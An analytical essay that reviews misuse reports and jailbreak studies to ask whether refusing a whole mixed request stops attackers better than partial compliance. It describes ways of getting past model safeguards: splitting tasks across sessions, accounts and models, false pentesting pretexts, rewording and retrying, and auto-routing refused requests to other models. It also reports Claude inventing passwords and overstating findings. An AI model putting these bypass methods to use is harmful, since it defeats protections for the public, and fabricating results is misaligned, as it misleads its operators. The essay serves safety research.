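AI companies publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. These reports show that real attackers split tasks, but we can't use them to estimate how often this works. The companies choose which cases to describe, and they rarely say how many requests the model refused. They also can't report attacks they never noticed, which are likely to include the best-disguised ones.

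*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group, which targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

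The group's software used Claude to divide each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing passwords, and handed these to other instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the instances carrying them out could not see the wider plan. This is close to what DecompBench simulates. But Anthropic says role-play was the key to getting Claude to take part. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defenses. Scanning a company's network is innocent if the company has agreed to it, so the tasks looked harmless partly because of this lie. Anthropic does not describe the group exploiting a partial answer to a mixed request.

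The handful of successful intrusions among 30 targets doesn't measure how often splitting succeeds, because whether a break-in worked also depended on the target's defenses and the quality of Claude's work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign, and Anthropic banned the accounts over the following ten days.

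A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including one that closely resembles the benchmark result. An Iranian attacker used free Claude accounts to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests. The attacker also broke the projects into benign-looking web-development requests, and Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when the work arrived in fragments over smaller sessions. The report gives no refusal rate for the fragments, so we can't tell whether the drop was as steep as in DecompBench.

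A group in northern Yemen divided its work in a similar way while using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over several sessions so that no single session revealed the full aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to work out why.

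OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes the same pattern among criminals. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious code, so the developer asked for building blocks instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that these gave the developer anything unavailable from public sources. If that is right, the model saved the developer time but did not make a new kind of attack possible.

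In these three cases, the attackers asked for the pieces in separate requests. Neither company describes an attacker building on a model's answer to the harmless part of a mixed request. The Iranian attacker and the Russian-speaking developer were refused outright but still asked for components.

Other attackers didn't need to split their tasks because their requests were mundane from the start. Anthropic describes a Russian buyer who used Claude to get around European export controls. Most of the work was looking up suppliers, requesting quotes and drafting tender documents, as any purchasing department does, though the buyer also had Claude help write briefings that openly described the evasion. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, and at least 25,000 users talked to them within two weeks. The instructions resembled those for an ordinary companion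 app, and no single conversation revealed the scheme to make money from the deception.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the abuse it finds in a gray zone of tasks like translating text, modifying code and building websites. It describes a group of Korean-language accounts, linked to malware development, that each seemed to stick to one narrow use. This may have been a deliberate attempt to spread an operation across accounts, or just how the team divided its work. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the accounts behind an influence operation used ChatGPT for clerical jobs such as extracting usernames and formatting data for spreadsheets. It is hard to call any of this exploiting a partial answer, because the requests had no visibly harmful part for the model to decline.

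Sometimes a model refuses some of a user's requests and helps with others. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Anthropic says Claude refused requests from two Iranian surveillance units for profiles of people and for propaganda, but helped with many of their requests for surveillance software. Across a whole operation, this amounts to partial compliance, but it happened because the model judged each request separately, so a rule for mixed requests would not have applied.

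The case closest to the foothold argument involves a company in Istanbul that sold election manipulation in Malaysia. Anthropic says the company ran about 1,000 fake social media accounts and produced dossiers of invented allegations. Claude refused or partially refused its requests at several points, once after identifying a document as material for political defamation. The company then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. Claude's objections may have shown the company what to change. But Anthropic doesn't say which refusals were partial, so we can't tell whether the partial refusals helped the company more than the full ones did.

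A Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic is better evidence that an explanation can help an attacker. The operator had Claude write criteria for scoring the work of a radio station's staff, scored their articles against them, and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the criteria, the operator relabeled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. The foothold argument warns about this kind of disclosure, since Claude had identified the problem and the operator only had to rename it. But the operator responded similarly to an outright refusal. After Claude declined to name real people as militants, the operator switched to attributing the claims to anonymous sources.

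Attackers also reworded their requests after full refusals in other cases. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest for an account that Anthropic links to China's security services. The user tried again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. Google describes someone who asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in an already compromised computer system. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The user then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got useful information, and kept using the same story for several weeks. Neither user is reported to have started from a partial answer.

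When rewording fails, an attacker can try another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. Anthropic found a particularly organized example in a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer its services. Some were trying to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. When Claude would refuse a request, a system built by the platform's developer automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model, so the researchers could get the withheld part of an answer without rewording anything.

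## Do earlier helpful answers lead models to give harmful ones later?

DecompBench cleared the conversation after every subtask, so the agents' earlier helpful answers can't explain why they completed so many harmful tasks. Testing whether one helpful answer makes a more harmful one likelier requires conversations in which the model can still see what it said before. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2025) made the idea prominent with Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that achieved high success rates against every chatbot tested. But a multi-turn attack can succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's earlier help.

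The foothold argument is based on the assumption that models give harmful answers because they tend to stay consistent with their earlier helpful ones. Language models learn to continue a text plausibly, and after two helpful replies the most plausible continuation may be a third helpful reply. Another possible cause is that the attacker spreads the harmful meaning over several messages, as in a decomposition attack, so that no single message gives the model a reason to refuse, regardless of its earlier answers.

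The attacker may also succeed just by making more attempts. If a model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, someone who tries six times has a 47% chance of getting at least one, even if the attempts don't affect each other. Of these explanations, only the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers would directly support the claim that those answers make it more likely to help with the next, worse step. Spreading a request's meaning across several messages depends on what the user writes, and a user can try again even after a refusal.

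### Agreeing to something milder first

The best evidence for consistency comes from experiments based on the foot-in-the-door technique, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser described in 1966. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, by asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. On average, the principles raised compliance with these requests from 33.3% to 72.0%.

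Commitment, the principle with the largest effect, has the model first do something milder of the same kind. It raised compliance from 18.8% to 100% for the insult and from 0.7% to 100% for the drug. Each figure comes from 1,000 conversations, so these differences are not due to chance.

However, the wording of the prompts also had large effects. Each principle had a control prompt that left out the persuasion but matched the length and tone. Compliance with the drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across these controls, even though they all asked for the same thing. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as a ranking of the principles. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion increased compliance only about half the time, and in the remaining cases compliance was already close to its maximum or minimum.

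A larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller but still substantial effect. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all reason before they answer, on requests about six regulated substances. Commitment raised average compliance from 47% to 83%, again more than any other principle.

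The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, which left room for persuasion to work, so the effect may be smaller for requests that models almost always refuse. In their published example, the control conversation has no earlier exchange, while the commitment version includes a related question and a complete answer that the model can imitate in both content and format. We therefore can't tell whether compliance rose because the model had already agreed to something or because it had an example to copy.

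Answering a harmless question first can make a model less likely to comply with a later request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent the same 60 final requests to nine models and varied only what came before them. Each final request asked for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which funeral provider is the least honest. When the models first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, compliance with the final request fell on all nine, by between 3.7 and 34.5 percentage points.

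Three of these models were the ones tested in the 2026 commitment experiment. After the harmless question, compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 46.0% to 11.5% on GPT-5 mini and from 14.2% to 3.7% on Gemini 3 Flash. The same models can evidently become more or less compliant after a helpful answer, depending on what they helped with and what the user asks next.

Jordan also tested requests from public safety benchmarks that the models sometimes refused. Most of these asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, so they were closer to the requests that worry developers. Asking a related harmless question first made little difference. On the five models with at least 30 such requests, the change in compliance ranged from a drop of about 3 points to a rise of about 5. Jordan ran each combination only once, so this test could have missed a modest effect.

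These experiments suggest that answering a milder version of the same request can raise compliance, but answering a question on the same topic may not. In the earlier bank example, help with the mail tool is related to the fraudulent email but is not a milder version of it. The commitment experiments more closely resemble a case where a user asks for two emails to a bank's customers, one genuine and one fraudulent, and receives only the genuine one.

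Research on people gives little guidance about the size of the effect in models. The 2025 experiment found effects about ten times as large as those typical of social science. Jordan studied the reverse of foot-in-the-door, called door-in-the-face, in which someone refuses a large request and then receives a smaller one. Reviews of human experiments put the correlation between door-in-the-face and compliance at only about 0.07 to 0.15. Jordan found that the technique raised compliance by 36.5 points on Claude Opus 5 and lowered it by 23.0 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

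### Gains from longer attacks

In tests of complete attacks, unsafe replies often become more common as a conversation goes on. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) began each of 466 conversations with a risky medical question and had GPT-4o mini write three follow-up messages, each responding to the latest reply. The share of GPT-4.1-mini's replies that were unsafe rose from 34.8% on the opening question to 77.7% on the second message, then stayed at about that level.

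The increase has to come from conversations in which the first reply was safe, so although it looks like momentum, the model had not yet given the unsafe help that was supposed to lead to more. Some of those safe replies may have been partially helpful, but Sheoran and Hao don't report results for them separately. Extra attempts can't explain the increase by themselves either, because the 77.7% counts only replies to the second message, not all conversations with at least one unsafe reply.

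The attacking model's instructions listed exploiting partial compliance as one possible tactic. But 51.1% of its second messages just restated the request, so it could have used that tactic in at most about half of the conversations. GPT-4.1-mini seems to have often given in because the user persisted.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 became safer as the conversation continued against the same attacking model. Its rate of unsafe replies fell from 31.8% on the opening question to 28.3%, 10.5% and 4.1% on the three follow-ups. It pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. A longer history can therefore make a model either more cautious or more compliant. The attacker adapted its follow-up messages to each model's replies, so the two models did not receive identical messages, but their results differ too much to support a general rule that longer conversations make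 models more compliant.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks of up to six messages. In the categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-message attacks increased the success rate by up to 44.8%. The comparison favors the longer attacks, though, because the researchers selected them for having already succeeded against several test models. The single-message attacks also came from a different generator.

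The gains were smaller when Song and colleagues applied their method to 50 new harmful goals:

| Model | One message | 2–6 messages | 7–10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Extending attacks beyond six messages did not consistently make them more successful. Repeating an attack could help much more. On Llama 3.1 8B, the main collection of attacks succeeded 68.2% of the time with one attempt and 93.8% within ten. On the DeepSeek model, scored by a different automated judge, ten attempts raised success from 26.6% to 77.9%. Each attempt used the same wording, so the improvement came entirely from variation in the model's replies.

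Song and colleagues also wrote every message in advance, so their attacks succeeded without adapting to anything the model disclosed, such as which part of a request it would answer. The model's earlier replies were still in the conversation, however, and may have influenced later ones.

The number of attempts and the choice of judge can even change which attack looks strongest. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful goals. They first allowed each attack its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per message, with no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if all three of their judges agreed. The success rates against GPT-5 were:

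| Attack | Original settings | Limited attempts | All judges agree | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from last place to second. Foot-In-The-Door, which relies most directly on growing commitment, fell from 71.1% to 7.6%, mainly because the other judges rejected most of its apparent successes. A judge may count a reply as a jailbreak if it declines the final request but contains some useful information. Calling this partial compliance a jailbreak exaggerates what the attacker obtained.

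Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that held up best, both adapt each message to the model's previous replies. This could mean that earlier replies help an attacker, as the foothold argument predicts, but they may help by showing the attacker what to write next rather than by making the model more compliant. *M2S* (2025) also reports that multi-turn attacks often work as well or better when condensed into a single message. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers doesn't easily explain this result, because the model hasn't agreed to anything beforehand.

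### Removing one earlier exchange

Deleting part of a conversation should show more directly whether that part mattered. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) took completed attacks, removed one earlier exchange at a time, and had the model answer the attacker's last message again. In successful attacks, 47.1% of the deletions led to a safe final answer, and the rest left it harmful. This percentage counts deletions, not attacks, so an attack with four earlier exchanges contributes four deletions, some of which may change the outcome while others don't.

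Almost half of the earlier exchanges appeared necessary, but each deletion removed both the user's message and the model's reply, so either could have been responsible. If the attacker had spread the harmful meaning over several messages, deleting one would remove part of the request. The last message might also refer to deleted text, and the model could give a harmless answer only because it lacked the context.

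Answering again introduces another problem, because a model can give different answers to the same conversation. He and colleagues don't report how often a harmful answer became safe when the model answered the complete conversation a second time. If 60% of new answers to the unchanged conversation were harmful, 40% of the deletions would appear to stop the attack even if the deleted exchanges had no effect. The procedure makes this kind of error more likely because every attack ended at its first harmful answer, even if the model would rarely give such an answer to that conversation.

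Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When He and colleagues removed exchanges from successful attacks, 52.9% of the deletions still led to a harmful answer, compared with only 5.9% for failed attacks. If success were mostly luck, these rates would be similar. Something about the goals or the remaining conversation must have made the successful attacks easier, but the test can't show that it was the model's earlier help.

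He and colleagues also recorded refusals in the first two exchanges of five-exchange attacks. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, but those on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rarely did. On a model like gpt-oss-20b, refusing part of a request might therefore make the harmful part harder to obtain, even if the model helps with the rest.

Jordan cites a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the first reply was a refusal. The study did not assign refusals at random, so an early refusal may only be a sign of a request that the model would have refused later anyway. A 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues, also cited by Jordan, gives better evidence that refusals themselves matter, because inserting artificial refusals into the conversation reduced attack success.

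An earlier refusal makes some models less likely to comply with a later request and others more likely, so developers can't assume that it always makes the next answer safer. In one of Jordan's conditions, the model refused a request on an unrelated topic before receiving the request for an opinion. The earlier refusal lowered compliance on five of the nine models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points, but raised it by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 on Claude Opus 4.5.

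### Evidence from inside the model

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text. They trained a classifier to use these numbers to distinguish harmful from harmless replies. Its training examples were single requests and their answers, and it sorted new examples of that kind with more than 99% accuracy. They then applied it to the final, harmful replies from five Crescendo conversations.

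Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the wording of each final reply fixed and changed only how much of the conversation preceded it. As they restored earlier exchanges, the classifier generally labeled less of the reply as harmful, and the same words moved towards what they call the "benign" region. This happened both in Llama 3 8B and in a version with extra training against jailbreaks. That training had reduced the success rate of single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%, but it reduced the success rate of automated Crescendo attacks only from 64.2% to 54.2%.

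To test whether the model's own earlier replies were responsible, the researchers blocked them from influencing how the model processed its final reply. In some conversations, more of the final reply then looked harmful, but in others little changed. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message made almost no difference, even though the model then had no earlier replies of its own to be consistent with.

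So the content of an earlier answer can affect a later one, apparently without the model treating that answer as a commitment it has made. The attacker still benefits from the model's help, because otherwise they would have to write those answers themselves. These results come from only five hand-written conversations and two versions of one small model, so they show that the effect can occur, but not how common it is.

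Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three small open-weight models under three kinds of multi-turn attack, including Crescendo. The models' representations of harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as the conversations progressed. This seems to be the opposite of what we might expect if context made harmful requests look innocent to the model.

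Husieva and Alvarez also looked for a pattern associated with refusal and found it only weakly related to the pattern for harmfulness. They interpret this to mean that the information that a conversation is harmful remains available inside the model but doesn't reliably produce a refusal. If so, a model could continue to help even if the earlier exchanges hadn't hidden the harm.

The two studies may be compatible because Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's final reply, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message. Their training examples also differed. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier, which labeled the replies harmless, had learned from isolated requests, while the clearest signal of harmfulness in the later study came from examples of multi-turn attacks. A detector trained on isolated requests might well miss something that one trained on conversations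 can find.

The signal may grow simply because later messages in an attack are more openly harmful, a possibility Husieva and Alvarez raise themselves. They also derived their refusal pattern indirectly, by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, and did not alter either pattern to see whether the model's answers changed. If their interpretation is right, though, developers could train models to stop an escalation partway without refusing the harmless questions that began it.

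### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned a partial reply or a full refusal and then measured the response to the same next request. Jordan comes closest, and its comparison at first appears to strongly support the foothold argument. In the door-in-the-face condition, the model first received a much larger demand, to rank every institution of that kind and declare the ranking objectively correct, and then the request for one opinion. Claude Opus 5 complied with the smaller request 42.3% of the time when it had cleanly refused the larger demand, and 97% to 98% of the time when it had answered that demand partially or fully.

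However, the model's own replies determined which group each conversation fell into. Opus 5 tended to refuse the larger demand on subjects where it was also reluctant to give a single opinion. Jordan's figures imply that it would have complied with those smaller requests only about 15% of the time if asked directly, compared with 29.3% across all 60. A partial ranking may also have contained the opinion that the user asked for next, so the model had nothing left to withhold. The user also asked for less each time, unlike an attacker who builds on earlier answers to ask for more.

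A better experiment would start every conversation with the same mixed request and insert a prepared reply as the model's first turn. The researchers would randomly choose whether that reply helped fully, helped partially or refused entirely. Every conversation would then end with the same harmful request. This should ask for something that none of the prepared replies contained, such as a second fraudulent email, because otherwise the full reply would already have provided it.

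A further group would receive the final request in a new conversation. Let $p_{\text{full}}$, $p_{\text{partial}}$, $p_{\text{refusal}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the probabilities of a harmful answer in the four groups. If models stay consistent with their earlier help, we should find

$$p_{\text{full}} > p_{\text{partial}} > p_{\text{refusal}}$$

Even if models give harmful answers more often after a partial reply than after a refusal, that would not be enough for the foothold argument, because a user who is refused can start a new conversation. Partial compliance gives an attacker an advantage through momentum only if the rate of harmful answers after a partial reply, $p_{\text{partial}}$, is also higher than the rate in a new conversation, $p_{\text{new}}$. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer 12% of the time after a partial reply, 4% after a full refusal and 15% in a new conversation.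 An attacker would then do better to start a new conversation than to build on the partial reply.

The researchers could separate the possible causes by adding a few more groups. Moving the partial reply into the user's message would test whether it matters that the model wrote it. Replacing the first exchange with an unrelated one of the same length would measure the effect of a longer conversation. They could also compare partial replies that explain what the model is withholding with ones that don't. Every group should get the same number of attempts, and the judges should check whether the final answer would help someone do harm.

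The experiment would need many different requests, since repeating a few adds much less information. In Jordan's data for Opus 5, the margin of error was 19.4 percentage points with ten repetitions of 10 requests and 8.7 with ten repetitions of 60 requests. The experiment would also need several models, with results reported for each, because an average could hide an effect of earlier helpful answers that exists in only some of them. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini started with almost the same rate of unsafe medical replies, but their rates moved in opposite directions under the same attacker.

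## Would refusing the whole request stop these attackers?

Even if partial replies make models more compliant later, refusing the whole request protects only against people who send mixed requests and change their plans when a model refuses. In the bank example, one message asks for help with a bulk-mail tool and for an email that impersonates a bank. How much protection comes from refusing both parts depends heavily on the sender. The table compares a model that refuses both with one that sets up the tool but won't write the email.

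| User | Under whole refusal | Under partial compliance | What whole refusal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a harmful aim and gives up when refused | Gets nothing | Gets the mail tool | Withholds the tool |
| Rewords after a refusal | Asks for the tool alone, keeps trying for the email | Has the tool, keeps trying for the email | Costs an extra message or two |
| Splits the task from the start | Gets the tool by asking for it alone | The same | Nothing |
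| Spreads the task over accounts or models | Gets the tool from one and the email from another | The same | Nothing |

### Users who react to a refusal

Refusing the whole request works best against someone who openly wants to defraud the bank's customers and gives up when a model refuses. But under the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, models should already stop helping once a user makes a harmful aim clear, even with things they would explain to anyone else. A stricter rule for mixed requests would matter only when the sender's aim is unclear, and then it would also turn away the person organizing a phishing exercise for staff.

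The mail tool also does no harm without a fraudulent email to send. Refusing the whole request therefore prevents a fraud only if the attacker would write that email or find it elsewhere, but wouldn't send a second message asking for the tool alone. Such people may exist, since writing a passable email is easier than configuring a mail server. But most people determined enough to supply the email themselves would probably also ask again for the tool.

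Some people respond to a refusal by sending the same prompt again, and this sometimes works. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studied 275,635 requests for stories from people who let researchers publish their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The models refused about 23% of the sexually explicit requests and 1.9% of the others. Among sensitive requests, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. For the average user, about 36% of the repeats after a refusal got past it.

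Repeating the request worked better in a new conversation. Among users who tried both, 28% of repeats in a new conversation succeeded, compared with 7% in the old one. A controlled test in *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. Inserting earlier refusals into the conversation cut compliance with ambiguous security requests from 75.3% to 57.8%. Users can avoid this effect by starting a new conversation, and the story writers routinely did. When Deshmukh and colleagues matched each revised prompt to its closest earlier version, 94.2% of the matches were in a different conversation.

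We can't count how many people gave up from the logs, because someone who left after a refusal sent no further prompt. People who want a story may also be more or less persistent than people who want to commit fraud. The models were older, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and o1-mini. Among the series of revised prompts that included a jailbreak, 83.1% had one in the opening prompt. Most of these users had apparently decided to use a jailbreak before the model refused that request, although refusals of other requests may have taught them to.

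A user can also respond to a refusal by asking for less. In Jordan's door-in-the-face tests, this did not significantly raise any model's compliance with requests from public safety benchmarks. The largest increase was 4.0 percentage points, on GPT-5 mini, and compliance on Claude Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points. What the smaller request asked for mattered more, and models that had refused to provide usable content would explain the same topic. Getting past a refusal this way is not always a successful attack, because a user who gets an explanation of how phishing emails deceive people still has no email to send.

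In the bank example, if the model refused the whole request, a user who rewords it would have to make one separate request for the mail tool. Refusing everything makes the email harder to get only if help with the tool would have made the model more compliant, and even then the user can open a new conversation.

### Users who never send a mixed request

An attacker who splits the task from the start asks only for the mail tool, as a charity would, and gets the same answer whether the model refuses mixed requests entirely or helps with the harmless part. The agents in DecompBench completed many split tasks even though the researchers cleared the history after every subtask. Because of that clearing, the agents never received a mixed request.

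Spreading a task over several accounts hides the connection between the pieces from a provider that looks at each account separately. Spreading it over several models also lets the attacker choose a model for each piece. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested a simple version of this strategy. A capable model with strong refusal training did the difficult but harmless parts of the task, and a weaker model that rarely refused did the easy but harmful parts.

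In one experiment, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 tasks. The capable model wrote an ordinary program without being told about the flaw, and the weaker model then added it. In a second experiment, with 130 tasks, the goal was a hacking script, and the weaker model itself chose which related but harmless problems to give the capable one.

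As a control, the researchers also had each model try the whole task alone, both in one request and in pieces, because splitting a task can make it easier even when the same model does every piece. The table gives the better of each model's two results, with Claude 3 Opus as the capable model.

| Task and weaker model | Weaker model alone | Claude 3 Opus alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed program, Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
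| Flawed program, Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed program, Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking script, Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

Claude 3 Opus failed alone because it refused at least 96% of the hacking tasks when asked directly, and almost all the requests for flawed programs. Llama 2 70B usually complied but couldn't do the tasks. Together they succeeded more than 40% of the time, even though Opus received only harmless requests. Opus, the more capable model, was in effect already refusing the whole request, and that didn't stop this attacker.

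The benefit of combining models varied a good deal. Mixtral could write many of the flawed programs alone, and adding Opus raised its success rate by only six percentage points, which could be due to chance. Llama 2 13B succeeded only 4.0% of the time even with help from Opus, so some models may be too weak to do their part of the task. GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked and contained the flaw, and another language model wrote the tasks, so the exact rates might differ in practice.

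All of these models are now old; Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Claude 3 in early 2024. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose with the capability of both the open and the safeguarded model, and they expected the problem to grow. However, as open models improve, attackers may also need less help from safeguarded ones, as happened with Mixtral. More recently, Kaunismaa and colleagues found that open models gained more from a safeguarded model's harmless answers when the safeguarded model was more capable, which suggests that the strongest models can still help attackers.

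The bank request is easy to divide this way. A capable model can configure the mail system, and a small model without safeguards can write a short email, which takes little skill. The attacker has no reason to send both requests to the capable model. If the capable model refuses a piece, the attacker can send that piece to another model. The platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude did this automatically.

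### Does a partial reply show attackers where to split?

A reply that lists what the model will and won't do is of little help to people who already know how to divide a task, but it might help a user who doesn't, because the list divides the task for them. This risk is the best remaining reason to prefer refusing the whole request, because it doesn't depend on momentum within a conversation or on an attacker with a plan.

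No study seems to have given some attackers partial replies and others whole refusals, then compared how far each group got. The closest is *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which studied guardrails, systems that check each action an AI agent proposes and block unsafe ones. The message that follows a blocked action can help the agent find an acceptable way to finish the user's task, but an attacker who reads the message can also use it to plan another attempt.

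The researchers had an attacking model read every message and adapt to it. They counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked. Without a guardrail, 95.0% of the attacks succeeded against the agent in this test. They then compared three guardrails:

| Guardrail | Successful attacks | Users' tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation, no training | 39.3% | 60.1% |
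| Explanation, after training | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Explaining why the guardrail had blocked an action helped attackers considerably but barely helped users. Training the guardrail against an attacker that read its messages removed most of this disadvantage. The guardrail learned both what to block and what to disclose. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, Man and colleagues kept the trained guardrail's blocking rules and changed only the messages. Replacing the fixed message with trained ones raised the share of users' tasks completed from 60.1% to 86.1%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 22%.

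What an explanation contains therefore seems to matter more than whether the guardrail gives one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to update a user's rent payment, but an attacker has changed the recipient. If the guardrail's message includes the rule for accepting a new recipient, the attacker learns what to fake. If it says that the user asked to change only the amount, the agent can correct the payment and the attacker learns nothing useful.

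These results don't transfer directly to chatbots. In this comparison, the attacker was a third party interfering with an honest user's task, while in a mixed request the user is the possible attacker. The guardrails also all blocked the unsafe action and differed in what they said afterwards, so the test didn't measure what an attacker gains when a model does the harmless half. The rate of successful attacks also rose from 1.2% to 2.7% on a benchmark where the attacker could not read the messages, so some of the effect may not come from what attackers learned.

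Refusing the whole request also gives attackers information. Suppose a request has two parts, and the user thinks each has a 50% chance of being acceptable. A partial reply shows whether each part is acceptable, which gives the user 2 bits of information. A model that answers only if both parts are acceptable reveals 0.81 bits on average, and the user can learn the rest by sending the parts separately, in at most two more messages. For a request with $n$ parts, a partial reply therefore saves the user at most $n$ messages. In the bank example it saves almost none, because anyone can guess which half the model will object to.

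This calculation assumes that the user can identify the parts, and it leaves out any suggestions the model volunteers. If a reply proposes safe requests that the user had not thought of, sending the original parts one by one would not uncover them. The risk then comes from the suggestions rather than from the help with the harmless part, and a model can give that help without making suggestions.

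More generally, the minimum number of queries an attacker needs depends on how much each reply discloses. Kaneko and Baldwin's lower bound is $\log_2(1/\delta)/I$ queries, where $\delta$ is the chance of error the attacker accepts and $I$ is the number of bits each reply leaks. An attacker who accepts a 1% chance of error needs at least about 664 queries if each reply leaks 0.01 bits, and about 66 if each leaks 0.1 bits.

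The formula is more reliable as a rule about scaling than as an exact minimum. For example, a reply that settled a yes-or-no question would leak one bit and end the search after one query, but the formula gives a minimum of about seven. Tests on seven models fit the scaling well. Attackers who adapted to what they saw needed about a thousand queries when they could see only the model's answers, and a few dozen when they could also see its reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin did not compare partial replies with refusals, so we don't know how many bits either one leaks in practice.

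A refusal leaks as little as 0.01 bits only when the attacker can already predict whether the model will refuse about 99.9% of the time, and so has little left to learn. An attacker who predicts correctly 99% of the time still learns 0.08 bits on average from seeing the outcome. If the attacker has no idea whether the model will answer, a bare refusal reveals a full bit about what the model allows.

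Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that outright refusals are often less effective than plausible but misleading answers, because people recognize a refusal as a safety measure and determined users try another route. Their study didn't test this claim, because it did not assign refusals to some participants and misleading answers to others. Misleading users would also break Anthropic's rule that Claude must not pass off deliberately poor work as its best, and an honest researcher who relied on the answer could be harmed.

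### People who lack the skill to do it themselves

Refusing the whole request might be more useful against novices, who may not know how to divide a task or where else to find help. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not vary refusals, but it compared novices with and without language models. The difference between the two groups indicates roughly how much refusing could have achieved, because a refusal can't take away more than the model would have contributed.

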